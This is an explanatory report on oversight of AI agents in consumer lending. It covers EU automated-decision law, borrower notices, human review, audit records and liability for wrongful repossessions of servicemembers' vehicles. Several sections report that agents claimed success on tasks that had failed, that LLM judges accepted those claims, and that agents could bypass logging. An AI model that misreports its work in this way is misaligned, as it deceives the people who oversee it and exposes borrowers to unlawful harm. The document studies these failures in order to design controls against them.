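In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The court reasoned that under SCHUFA's interpretation, the bank might be unable to explain the score, and the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to.

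The same reasoning could apply to a sanctions alert that a bank follows automatically. *SCHUFA* concerned a prediction about repayment, but Article 22 isn't limited to such predictions. A name-matching score is also a probability, and a refusal based on it has the same effect on the applicant.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result. The explanation could show how a change in her data would have altered the outcome, but a complex formula alone would not be enough. If the company claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to disclose it to a court or regulator, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest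 in secrecy.

This goes further than Regulation B, which doesn't require the lender to explain why a factor counted against an applicant. For a sanctions check, the explanation can be as short as "If we had compared your date of birth, we would have ruled out the match."

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. The consumer can get an explanation, give her view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so a lender can't avoid the right by having an employee approve the agent's answer. If the lender rejects her application after such an assessment, it must tell her that the assessment involved automated processing and that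 she has a right to a human assessment.

A pure legal-status check probably falls outside that right. Under the directive, creditworthiness is the prospect that the consumer will meet her obligations, and a sanctions listing prevents a loan however likely she is to repay. (The EU AI Act's category for credit also refers to creditworthiness.) Insolvency is harder to classify because it can both restrict what a lender may do and indicate whether someone will repay. A work permit is also harder to classify when the lender considers it as evidence of future income.

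If an agent combines these checks into a single "not eligible" result, the lender may be unable to tell which rights the applicant has. Lenders can avoid this problem by offering a human review of any refusal, which adds little work if wrong matches are rare. Doing so also prepares them for the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027 and covers customer checks, including sanctions checks. When automated processing leads to a refusal, the regulation requires meaningful human intervention and generally allows the customer to get an explanation and challenge the decision.

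Article 22 is also broader than the US notice rules. If an agent alone refused the cap or ordered the repossession, a European borrower in a position like the reservist's could have a right to contest either decision, but ECOA gives the reservist no equivalent right.

### A notice the borrower can use

An agent filling in a standard form after a false sanctions match might produce this:

> We cannot approve your application. Reason: unable to verify information.

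The applicant might reasonably respond by sending another pay stub. A more useful notice, apart from the standard ECOA wording and the contact details, would read:

> On 9 November 2026 we refused your application for a car loan because a credit report showed your name as a possible match to the US Treasury's sanctions list. The report came from the credit bureau named below, which did not make this decision. We compared your name but not your date of birth. To correct this, you can send us a copy of your passport or driving licence, and a member of staff will review the match within five working days. You can also request a free copy of the report within 60 days and dispute the alert with the bureau.

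US law requires the notice to include the reason for the refusal and the credit bureau's details, but not the list of what the lender compared or the offer of a staff review. The list is also useful before the notice goes out. If the lender's software must list the details it compared and finds that nobody checked the date of birth, it can send the case to a person instead of refusing the loan.

When a lender refuses the cap, it could voluntarily send a similar notice with the date of the DMDC search, the date for which it checked the borrower's military status, and the result. The notice should explain that the database can miss recent or short periods of service, and that the borrower can send her orders until 180 days after her service ends. If the DMDC's record is wrong, she may also need to ask her branch's personnel office to correct it, since the lender can't.

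A notice after a repossession comes too late to prevent the harm. The lender should ask in its earlier letters about missed payments whether any borrower on the loan is in military service or has received orders, and give a number to call. If the answer is yes, the lender should pause the repossession while someone checks. If nobody replies, the lender still has to run its searches, because a borrower who is already on duty may not have opened the letter.

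## When does human review catch an agent's mistakes?

A lender can't count on borrowers to catch an agent's mistakes, so it usually asks an employee to check the agent's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Experiments suggest that people catch some kinds of mistake far better than others and also discard good advice.

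### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The test closest to lending comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany.

In the lending half, members of the public first played the borrowers. Each received 100 units of experimental money, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. The researchers used the results to train two models to predict who would repay well, a "generic" one that used gender and nationality and a "fair" one that ignored them. The bankers then chose between two borrowers at a time, 12 times over, with or without advice from one of the models. Their pay depended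 on how much one of their chosen borrowers had repaid. The researchers told them whether relying on their model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them about the bias. The discriminatory model favoured men and Germans, and its advice shifted the professionals' choices against women and Italians, so human oversight did not stop the bias.

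However, the professionals often went against the models' ratings. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either model, and the people with AI advice earned no more than those without it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that they had found the opposite, algorithm aversion. But a reviewer who gives a model's advice a little weight whether it is right or wrong will absorb some of its bias and still disregard much of its good advice.

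The experiment is a limited guide to reviewing decisions about legal status, because a reviewer can check a borrower's military orders, while the bankers had no document that could settle who would repay more.

### Which errors people notice

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested people on checking facts. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the answers themselves and planted several kinds of error:

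| Planted error | Share caught | A similar error in a military check |
|---|---|---|
| A mistyped figure | 82 percent | A wrong digit in a Social Security number |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | About 77 percent | The reporting date used as the date the orders arrived |
| A figure that broke the rules on what to count | 31 percent | Treating a reservist as unprotected until she reports |

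Most participants missed the errors that required applying the rules, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. In another table, the AI's answer was right, but seeing why required knowing an accounting rule, and only 21 percent of participants judged it correctly. A reviewer may therefore be good at spotting an agent's copying errors but poor at spotting its legal errors.

The participants were not trained lending staff. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine earlier studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real work. Trained reviewers would probably do better than the 31 percent, though no comparable figure for military status appears to exist.

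However, four of the seven answers that counted towards the online workers' scores were wrong. In the invented portfolio of overdue accounts, only about one cleared account in 4,900 should not have been cleared. A full-time reviewer who spent five minutes on each file would see one roughly every ten weeks. Neither experiment tested whether people stay alert when errors are that rare.

### Testing the person and the agent together

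An agent's accuracy alone doesn't show how well the lender's process works, because reviewers can ignore good advice or accept bad advice. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of US benefit systems, traces this lesson to the telephone help line of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.

In 1989 the IRS piloted software that told its staff which questions to ask callers. Early results suggested that accuracy had improved by 21 percentage points. The GAO found that the IRS had not considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office then refused further money until the IRS did more testing. The IRS's own system of test calls to the help line, set up the year before, was well suited to this testing.

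In a more recent failure, by contrast, staff did unnecessary checks. Connecticut introduced a bot that sorted food assistance renewals and marked those that needed no further review. Staff didn't have to verify its work, but some distrusted the bot and redid its work, and the average time to a decision rose. Some thought the bot's requests for review came from a colleague who was shirking. Testing the bot alone would not have revealed these problems.

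A lender can run a similar test on files whose answers it already knows, comparing staff alone, the agent alone, and staff who can see the agent's answer. Suppose staff alone find 90 of 100 protected borrowers, the agent alone finds 95, and the two together find 93. Review has then made the results worse than the agent's alone, and the lender should find out which correct answers the staff overturned.

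### Four ways to arrange the review

A lender can have people approve every case, review only the cases the agent refers to them, or check a random sample afterwards. It can also use software to run a second check. These methods fail in different cases, so a lender may need more than one.

| Arrangement | What it catches best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | Errors visible in the evidence the reviewer opens | Questions the agent never raised, and errors the reviewer accepts |
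| Review of referred cases | Doubtful cases that reach a person | Confident errors |
| Random sample afterwards | Common errors | Rare errors, and harm already done |
| Second check by software | Skipped steps and conflicting data, on every account | Errors that both checks share |

If staff spent five minutes approving each of the 98,525 cleared accounts, they would need about 8,200 hours and would find at most 20 mistakes. The lender can reduce this work by requiring approval for each repossession instead of each status check. If one in 50 cleared accounts went on to repossession, reviewers would spend about 164 hours on about 1,970 files.

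Moving the approval from finished status checks to repossession orders also lets the reviewer see accounts the agent failed to flag. If the agent doesn't recognise a caller's remark as a hint of military service, it opens no case, so the reviewer has no status check to approve and never sees the account. But the lender must issue an order before it can repossess the car, so a person who must approve each order will see the account.

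### Why referrals miss the confident error

Reviewing only the cases that an agent refers to staff saves the most staff time. The identity-checking system of Guda and colleagues, for example, referred about one case in five. This approach catches mistakes if the agent assigns low confidence to the cases it gets wrong.

An agent often has no reason to be unsure about a borrower's military status, because a false negative from the Defense Manpower Data Center (DMDC) looks the same as a true one. The agent reads the result correctly, records "not protected" and closes the case without human review. The borrower may be the first person to learn of the mistake, after the lender has repossessed the car.

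Agents can also be wrong about what they have done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 recorded attempts at customer-service tasks by agents using eight families of models. Of these attempts, 1,730 failed. The agent claimed success in 45 percent of the failed airline attempts and 47 percent of the failed retail attempts. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database showed none, and a referral system would treat the case as finished.

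The figure was only 3 percent in the telephone-support tasks, where a simulated customer could independently check whether the agent's fix had worked. Advani cautions that one such setting can't prove that this check caused the difference, but the result supports relying on the query log rather than the agent's own report.

Two agents that are about equally accurate can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which two systems differed by 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. Reaching a reliability target of 76 percent required people to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases but only 29.6 percent of the other's. A plausible explanation is that the second system was better at identifying its doubtful cases. A lender comparing agents should therefore measure how many mistakes each agent makes and how many of those it refers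 for human review.

Referrals shouldn't depend only on the agent's reported uncertainty. Regardless of the agent's confidence, ordinary code can send a file to a person whenever the borrower has mentioned the National Guard or Reserve, the lender has no Social Security number for the borrower, or a document in the file conflicts with the search result.

### What a random sample can find

Checking a random sample of closed cases is a good way to find common errors. If an agent wrongly rejected 5 percent of requests for the interest cap, a sample of 300 decided requests would contain about 15 wrongful rejections.

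Missed protections are much rarer. The agent missed 20 among 98,525 cleared accounts, or about 0.02 percent. A random sample of 300 of these files has only about a 6 percent chance of including even one miss (1 − 0.9998³⁰⁰). To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the lender would have to review about 13,700 files.

Finding no errors in a sample of 300 is also weak reassurance, because the true error rate could still be nearly 1 percent. At that rate, the agent would have missed about 980 borrowers in this portfolio, almost everyone the law protects.

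The lender can improve its odds by choosing files where a miss is more likely:

- borrowers known to be in the Reserve or National Guard;
- accounts with recent orders or a recent mention of deployment;
- borrowers with common names or a changed surname;
- files with no Social Security number or date of birth.

Suppose 3,000 cleared accounts fit this description and 12 of the 20 misses are among them. The calculation is the same, but the odds are very different:

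| Where the lender draws its 300 files | Misses in that group | Chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All 98,525 cleared accounts | 20 | 6 percent |
| 3,000 targeted accounts | 12 | 72 percent |
| 3,000 targeted accounts, chosen less well | 4 | 34 percent |

Reviewers may not notice a mistake in a case they draw. If they recognised only 31 percent of the mistakes in the cases they drew, as did the participants who had to apply a rule in Beck and colleagues' test, their chance of finding one would fall from 72 percent to about 31 percent.

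A targeted sample also excludes the other eight misses, which are in accounts that nobody thought were risky, so the lender should keep part of the sample random. With 200 targeted files and 100 random ones, it would still have about a 57 percent chance of drawing a miss. It shouldn't quote the error rate among the targeted files as the rate for the whole portfolio, because it chose those files for being more likely to contain errors.

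### A second check by software

Software can check every account, which avoids the sampling problem, but it catches the agent's mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. The weakest check of this kind is asking another language model to read the agent's work. In Advani's study, five models judged whether claims of success were true. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The models tended to accept confident closing messages as true.

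Simple statistical programs based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks they had not seen in training. When they flagged as many cases as the best judge, they found four to eight times as many false successes. But they were trained on labelled examples from similar customer-service tasks, so a lender would first need to collect and label its own agent's failures.

Requiring an AI reviewer to record more doesn't reliably help. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) tested two fairly small models by having them copy out a key figure before judging another agent's plan. Across 288 cases, one model's fully correct answers fell from 23 to 17. The other's rose from 24 to 34, but it broke the task's rules more often.

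A better second check uses different evidence. A lender could search the DMDC database again a month later for every cleared account, using the original status date. A result that changed from "no" to "yes" would suggest that the military reported a call-up late. This check wouldn't find Guard duty that never reaches the database. It might also come after the lender had taken the car, but the lender could then return it without waiting for a complaint.

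The check should also cover how the agent reached its answer. Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of the attempts a benchmark had counted as successes. For example, an agent that skips the military search will usually still reach the right answer, because most borrowers are civilians.

### Letting the agent protect but not deny

Missed protections harm borrowers far more than short delays harm lenders. A lender can therefore let the agent pause enforcement or extend protection on its own, but leave decisions to deny or end protection to a person.

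For the reservist with the car loan, the agent could place a hold after her phone call and apply the 6 percent cap when her orders arrive. Only a person could refuse or end the cap, release the hold, or state in an affidavit that she isn't serving. If no reviewer gets to the file in time, the hold stays.

A rule that a person must approve every denial has a loophole if the lender reads "deny" too narrowly. An agent that clears a repossession denies the borrower protection, even if she never asked for it. The lender should count every clearance that leads to enforcement as a denial and require a person's approval. Otherwise the rule would not cover repossessions that the agent confidently but wrongly clears.

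Wisconsin used a similar rule for unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Ho and colleagues describe a model that examined claims whose payments the state had put on hold. It could lift the hold or leave the claim to staff, but it couldn't reject anyone. Officials credited it with clearing the backlog in a month. Michigan, by contrast, used automated software to accuse nearly 40,000 applicants of fraud, and 93 percent of the accusations were wrong.

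State auditors found that the Wisconsin model's projected weekly error rates ranged from 5.5 to 26.8 percent, and they criticised the agency for not monitoring accuracy after the initial tests. The model could only approve claims or pass them on, so many of its errors were presumably payments to people who didn't qualify.

A lender would face similar costs. If the agent applied the cap to all 495 wrongly flagged borrowers in the hypothetical portfolio, and each had a loan like the reservist's, a two-month wait for review would cost the lender about $119,000. Some borrowers might also falsely claim a deployment to delay a repossession. These costs give the lender a reason to make the agent less sensitive, but it would then miss more borrowers who are entitled to protection, which is the error the rule is meant to prevent.

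Pauses can also hurt borrowers. Interest and missed payments build up during a pause, so a borrower who turns out to be unprotected may owe more at the end. Until someone reviews a possible sanctions match, pausing the loan has much the same effect on an applicant like Sergio Ramirez as refusing it. The rule works best for existing loans, and a paused application needs a short deadline for a person to act.

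### The case against a human veto

Some critics would object that the asymmetric rule gives the most serious decisions to human reviewers, who are less consistent than the model. The Joint Research Centre's results support this objection. Most of the professionals it studied would have done better by following the model, and their preferences about gender and nationality influenced whom they chose.

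Staff in public agencies also make many mistakes without AI. Ho and colleagues report that in 1987 the IRS help line gave wrong or incomplete answers 38 percent of the time. In 2023, agencies handled nearly half of food assistance denials improperly or without adequate notice. If regulators require proof of accuracy for software but not for the staff it would replace, they may keep a worse system in place.

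Inconsistency among human reviewers is a good reason to test them and to stop them from overruling clear dates on instinct, but a weaker reason to let the agent deny protection alone. A lender can require both the fixed code and a person to agree before it enforces a loan. An inconsistent reviewer could then delay a lawful repossession but couldn't authorise one that the code has blocked. The main remaining danger is that the code is wrong and the reviewer accepts its answer without checking.

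Claims processing at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows that leaving decisions to humans does not guarantee accuracy. An official told Congress that the VA's claims software "does not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*. The average processing time had fallen from 141 to 81 days. The VA reported that it decided 94 percent of individual issues correctly, but only 83.31 percent of whole claims, because one wrong issue makes the claim wrong. If each claim had three issues, each with an independent 94 percent chance of being right, about 83 percent of claims would be right (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.83). A repossession file also depends on several findings, so a lender should measure accuracy by borrower as well as by step.

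### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to see the image of the military orders and the full DMDC result, including the details the agent searched for. A longer explanation from the agent is a poor substitute for this evidence. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants who received analyses written by a language model showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy and did not rely on the AI more appropriately.

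More information can hide an error. *Credit where credit is due*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested whether consumers could spot mistakes in automated credit decisions. Listing the data behind a decision made wrong data harder to spot but helped people challenge faulty logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. A lender should test its review screen with each kind of error it wants staff to catch.

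The reviewer can record her own answer before she sees the agent's. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) used this order in a loan approval experiment to see how advice changed people's decisions. Answering first takes longer, so a lender might reserve it for repossessions and a sample of other cases.

Reviewers also need enough time, but the research doesn't show how much. Beck and colleagues found no simple correlation between time and accuracy, although slower participants were more accurate once the analysis controlled for other differences between them. Bonus pay didn't help, and neither did showing participants three wrong answers at the start, so a brief demonstration of the agent's mistakes may not make staff more careful. A lender can set a realistic daily caseload by timing reviewers on files with known errors and seeing when they start to miss them.

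The reviewer must be able to stop the repossession herself, and doing so should take no more effort than approving it. When Beck and colleagues required people to supply the right figure for each answer they rejected, people rejected fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed (68 percent with the requirement, 66 percent without). That would be a bad trade in a repossession check, where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than questioning a right one. European borrowers' right to human intervention would also mean little if reviewers had the authority to overrule the agent but were afraid to use it. In follow-up interviews, the Joint Research Centre's participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

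The lender should measure how often each reviewer reverses the agent, but a low rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped reading. To find out which, the lender can plant files with known errors. *From Text to Trust* defines overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that a person accepts. If a team receives 100 planted errors and approves 40, its overreliance is 40 percent, even if few complaints arrive. Reviewers should learn their results, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they got no feedback. The lender should also compare reversals across groups of borrowers, because a reviewer can introduce a bias the agent didn't have.

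## What must the record of a decision contain?

The record of a determination has to show the search results, so that a reviewer can question them. It also has to show what the lender checked for each borrower, so that the lender can identify who was affected if it later finds a fault. Reviewers and lenders sometimes need this evidence years after the agent did the work.

Guda and colleagues give the most detailed public account of building such records. Their agents check the identities of applicants for a US consumer credit product. They search outside sources, apply a written policy and can stop someone from getting credit, so they raise many of the same problems as agents that check military status.

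### The identity-checking system

Before the company used agents, its staff and fixed rules handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days. Reviewers worked across several systems and wrote free-form notes, so the company could reconstruct the reasons for some decisions but not for others.

One agent coordinates four others in a fixed order. The four agents verify the identity document, retrieve credit bureau data, check which bank payment rules apply, and determine whether the applicant needs extra verification. Each returns a structured result, and the coordinating agent combines these into a recommendation, with reasons, to pass, refer or reject the applicant.

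About four in five cases finish the same day. The rest go to people, who complete them within a week. Some applicants in this second group may wait longer than before, although difficult cases were probably slow under the old process too.

Guda and colleagues report on their own system, and its operating records are confidential. They give no error rate, so the faster times don't show whether the decisions were right. Internal reviews found the records good enough to document refusals, but that doesn't show the refusals were correct.

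### Two failures and their repairs

At first, the system logged its calls to databases and other tools without the case number, so an auditor who started from a refused application couldn't reliably find the searches and policy documents behind the refusal. The team then required every call to include the case number, which meant changing and retesting every tool. A lender could likewise hold thousands of DMDC certificates and be unable to show which one it relied on before a particular repossession.

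In the other failure, the agents followed the outdated policy and asked customers for unnecessary verification. The compliance team had dropped an extra check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy was in the system, but nobody had approved it for use, so the agents kept applying the old one. The internal audit found the problem before the system's monitoring did.

The paper describes the approval step as the fix for this failure in one place and as its cause in another. Approval alone can't prevent the failure, because the old policy stays in use until someone approves the new one. Guda and colleagues propose that the system also apply each policy only between the start and end dates that the compliance team sets. If a newer version is waiting for approval, the affected cases should go to a person.

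Their customers suffered extra checks, but the same delay after an extension of foreclosure protection could cost a servicemember her home.

### Five conditions on a case record

From this experience, Guda and colleagues derive five conditions that every case should meet. The right-hand column applies them to a repossession check.

| Condition | In a repossession check |
|---|---|
| Every step carries the same case number | The borrower's phone remark, the DMDC search, her orders and the hold all share one number |
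| The agent uses only the tools its role allows | It can place a hold but can't release one |
| Every policy it applies is approved and in force at the time | The rule protects reservists from the day they receive their orders |
| The model receives only extracted fields, without personal identifiers | It sees the dates of service but not the Social Security number |
| An auditor can reconstruct the basis of the decision from the case number alone | She can find the searches, the rule and the facts that led to the result |

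The fourth condition is hard to meet when an agent has to read military orders. The identity-checking system removes free text before anything reaches the model, and sends any case that needs information outside the predefined fields to a person. A paragraph in the orders that changes the reporting date or names the legal authority for Guard duty might not fit any field. A lender could use its own systems to run the model that reads the orders, or have staff read the unusual ones.

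### What the theorem proves

At the end of each case, a program collects everything logged under the case number and tests it against the five conditions. It checks that the event numbers have no gaps and that the record contains a valid policy, evidence that the system removed personal data, and a decision with the tool calls that led to it. If anything is missing or wrong, the system sends the case to a person and doesn't save the agent's decision as final.

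Guda and colleagues prove that this program returns "complete" if, and only if, the case meets all five conditions. The proof is short because the program tests the conditions more or less one by one. It depends on several assumptions:

- every tool call and every call to the model passes through the logging point;
- the log stores every field that the program tests;
- the information the program trusts is right, such as the agent's permissions and the approval status of each policy;
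- the software that removes personal data runs where the law allows that data to be;
- nobody can alter or delete log entries.

The most fragile assumption is that every event passes through the logging point, and Guda and colleagues call a bypass the main way the guarantee fails in practice. Each logged event gets the next number in its case, so a deleted event leaves a gap, but an event that bypasses the log never gets a number and leaves no gap. If an old script can send orders straight to the repossession company, the lender's record of a case will look complete even when the repossession order is missing.

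Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field the log doesn't store, nobody can determine from the log, however many events it contains, whether the agent followed the rule. For example, a lender that doesn't record when reservists received their orders can't show whether its repossessions before they reported for duty were lawful.

Even when every assumption holds, a complete record can accurately document a wrong decision. If the military reports a reservist's call-up late, the case can meet all five conditions even though the lender repossesses the car unlawfully. Guda and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The outdated policy could also have passed the test if the system still listed it as approved and in force.

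The records also leave out people who never became a case. About one in nine applicants had only one working contact channel, such as a phone number but no email address. The system required two, so these applicants never entered the pipeline and have no case record. A lender's records will have a similar gap if borrowers give up on a phone menu before they can mention their military service.

### Finding what the log omits

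Lenders can protect a log by storing with each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. This protection can add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds when software checked each action beforehand and kept a tamper-evident record.

Signing a log protects only the entries already in it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness, because a signed log can pass every integrity test and still omit an action. To test completeness, an auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write.

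The lender can check its repossession records against the repossession company's list of orders received. Every order on that list should match a determination record, and every order in the lender's records should appear on the list. An order with no determination record suggests that something bypassed the logging point. This check won't reveal an interest cap that an agent wrongly refused, since no outside company acts on the refusal. To look for those, the lender could compare its incoming mail and uploads with its list of decided requests.

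### Four agents with four logs

The evidence can also exist but be scattered across separate logs. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a hypothetical mortgage application that passes through four agents, which assess credit, verify income, value the property and make the underwriting decision. Each agent keeps its own log in its own database.

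The credit agent estimates that debt payments would take 32 percent of the applicant's stated income. The income agent then checks his pay and calculates the share as 35.3 percent. Both figures are below the lender's 43 percent limit, and the underwriting agent approves the loan.

Six months later, a federal examiner wants to know why. She can see both percentages, but no log connects them. She can't tell whether the applicant overstated his income, whether the underwriting agent considered the change, or whether a person granted an exception. In the scenario, she needs four and a half hours to reconstruct the decision, compared with half an hour from a unified log, though both times are illustrative rather than measured.

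All four databases in the example include the application number, but that shared number isn't enough to explain a decision. Each entry also needs to identify the earlier entries the agent relied on, including their versions. If a repossession agent acts on another agent's note that the borrower is "not protected", the record should lead back through the note to the DMDC result and the date of the search.

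The permission for an action can get lost in the same way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for properly authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. Agents in the middle of a chain can cause this by discarding or summarising the original instruction. A manager's request to "prepare this account for repossession" could reach the last agent as "repossess".

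*KYA* (2026) proposes one chained log for a bank's four loan agents, one of which screens applicants against the sanctions list. The shared log would make the order of events easier to follow, but the agents would still have to record which results they used.

### A sample record

Suppose the reservist with the car loan misses payments before she reports for duty, and the lender considers repossession on 15 April 2026. She has uploaded her orders, but her unit hasn't yet reported the call-up. An invented record of the check might look like this:

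| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Case and question | Case 4471: may the lender repossess without a court order? | Loan system |
| Loan | Signed 10 June 2025; first instalment paid 10 July 2025; no co-borrower | Loan system |
| Identifiers used | Full name, date of birth and Social Security number, stored separately under a reference code; former surname also searched | Search software |
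| Query time | 15 April 2026, 09:14, for status on 15 April 2026 and on 10 June 2025 | Search software |
| Certificates | Full DMDC files for both names and both dates; no active duty and no call-up found | Search software |
| Orders supplied | Photograph uploaded 10 April; orders dated 1 March; report on 1 May | Document store, with dates extracted by the agent and confirmed by the reviewer |
| Date orders received | 1 March, according to the borrower's message of 10 April | Document store |
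| Waiver | None found in the loan file | Document store |
| Rule version | Repossession rule 7, approved by counsel and in force since 15 January 2026 | Rule code |
| Date calculation | 15 April falls after receipt on 1 March and before reporting on 1 May; first instalment paid before service | Rule code |
| Outcome | Court order or valid waiver needed; certificate conflicts with orders | Rule code |
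| Agent | Model, version, settings and instructions; its notes, labelled as inference | Agent software |
| Reviewer | Employee 118 opened the orders and certificates at 10:40 and recorded "protected" at 10:46, before seeing the agent's answer | Review screen |
| Action | Repossession order stopped at 09:16; hold remains; employee 118 to contact the Army about the missing call-up | Loan system |

If the record contained only the certificates, this repossession would look lawful. An auditor also needs the orders and their date of receipt to see why the lender stopped it, and the rule version to check whether the code used the right test. The search entries should include failed and repeated attempts, because an agent that tried three spellings and kept one clean result would otherwise appear to have searched only once.

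The last column names who writes each piece of evidence, as Zhao advises. If the agent wrote every row, one of its errors or fabrications could affect the whole record.

The reviewer's approval must also identify exactly what she approved. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a user's confirmation for one email, but the separate system that issues permissions has no approval for that recipient and attachment. Provided that system's log is complete, the email disproves the firm's claim. A lender's approval should likewise specify the account, the vehicle and the certificates. Otherwise, an agent could treat approval of last month's search as permission to act on a new one.

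### The agent's explanation is not proof

If a lender asks the agent to explain how it reached its answer and keeps the explanation, that text shows only what the model wrote. A language model can write "I searched the DMDC and found no active duty" without having searched, and an agent in the handbook tests made a similar false claim.

An explanation can also describe steps the agent really took and still give the wrong reason for the result. The model might cite the certificate when a dealer's cover note had changed its answer. A query log would show that the agent opened both documents, but not how much each influenced the model. This is another reason to let ordinary code apply the rule, since an auditor can rerun its calculation.

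The agent's explanation can still show the lender what to investigate. If it mentions a search that isn't in the query log, either the agent made a false claim or the search bypassed the logging point, and the lender should find out which.

### Running the check again

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard format that would let an outside auditor repeat an agent's checks. The format would record each claim's source, the method used and a fingerprint of the source document. The auditor could then confirm that a reported date matches the stored record, or that a quoted policy contains the quoted words.

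Claims that rest on a model's judgment are harder to reproduce. Models run by outside vendors don't always give the same answer to the same input, even at their most repeatable settings. An auditor can rerun the model on the same inputs and compare the answers, but a different answer wouldn't prove that the first one was wrong.

The format is still a proposal. Kadaboina tested its logic and ran a small experiment on reviewing computer code, but did not try it on regulated decisions. He also acknowledges that there is no settled precedent on whether replaying a model's judgment would satisfy a regulator.

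Repeating a database search may not give the same result either. If the lender searches the DMDC database again for a borrower's status on 15 April 2026, it may find a call-up that the military didn't report until May. The new result would help the borrower, but it wouldn't show what the lender saw in April, so the lender must keep the original certificate. The original record matters even more for an MLA check, because the lender isn't allowed to repeat the check after making the loan.

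### How long to keep the record

Under the EU AI Act, companies that use high-risk AI systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, as Guda and colleagues note. Six months would be too short for many disputes over military status. The allegations against CarMax, for example, covered repossessions going back almost eight years before the settlement. A lender that had deleted its certificates after six months could not have used them to defend any of those repossessions.

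Keeping everything for that long is risky because the record links a Social Security number to debts, missed payments and military orders that may reveal where someone serves and when she will be away from home. A thief, or another of the lender's agents with no reason to see the record, could use this information.

Deleting the identifiers would reduce the danger but would also remove evidence. If the agent searched with one wrong digit, an auditor can find the mistake only by comparing the number it used with the right one. The lender can keep the numbers in a restricted store and put a random reference code in the main record. An ordinary hash of a Social Security number is a poor substitute for the random code, because a computer can try all one billion possible nine-digit numbers until it finds the match.

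The lender could delete the agent's drafts and intermediate notes fairly soon, unless a complaint or lawsuit requires them. It should keep the certificate, the dates, the rule version, the outcome and the approval for as long as someone could challenge the repossession. It should keep the orders just as long, in the restricted compliance file, because without them no one can check whether the agent misread them.

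The lender should also log each deletion, with its date and the retention rule that allowed it. Otherwise, an auditor who finds no certificate can't tell whether the lender deleted it on schedule or never ran the search.

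## Who answers when an agent gets it wrong?

Suppose the records show that an agent misread the reservist's orders and cleared her car for repossession. Six companies or offices may have contributed: the lender, the servicer, the vendor that sold the agent, the developer of its language model, the supplier of the status data and the contractor that towed the car. The reservist can generally hold the lender responsible, whatever the others did. Some of the others may also be liable to her directly, and contracts determine how the companies divide the cost.

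### Why the lender remains liable

A lender is strictly liable for a repossession that violates the SCRA, whether a clerk, a vendor or a language model made the mistake. The lender also can't treat the agent as a separate party. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada and ordered the airline to pay a customer who had relied on its chatbot's wrong answer about refunds. That decision doesn't bind US courts, but US bank regulators take the same view of banks' legal duties.

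Under section 4041 of title 50, the Justice Department can sue anyone who engages in a pattern or practice of violating the Servicemembers Civil Relief Act, or who commits a violation that raises an issue of significant public importance. It can recover damages for the borrowers and a civil penalty, originally capped at $55,000 for a first violation and $110,000 for later ones. Inflation adjustments have raised both limits, which is why CarMax and Village Capital each paid $79,380. An agent makes a pattern of violations more likely because one wrong instruction can affect every reservist whose account the agent handles.

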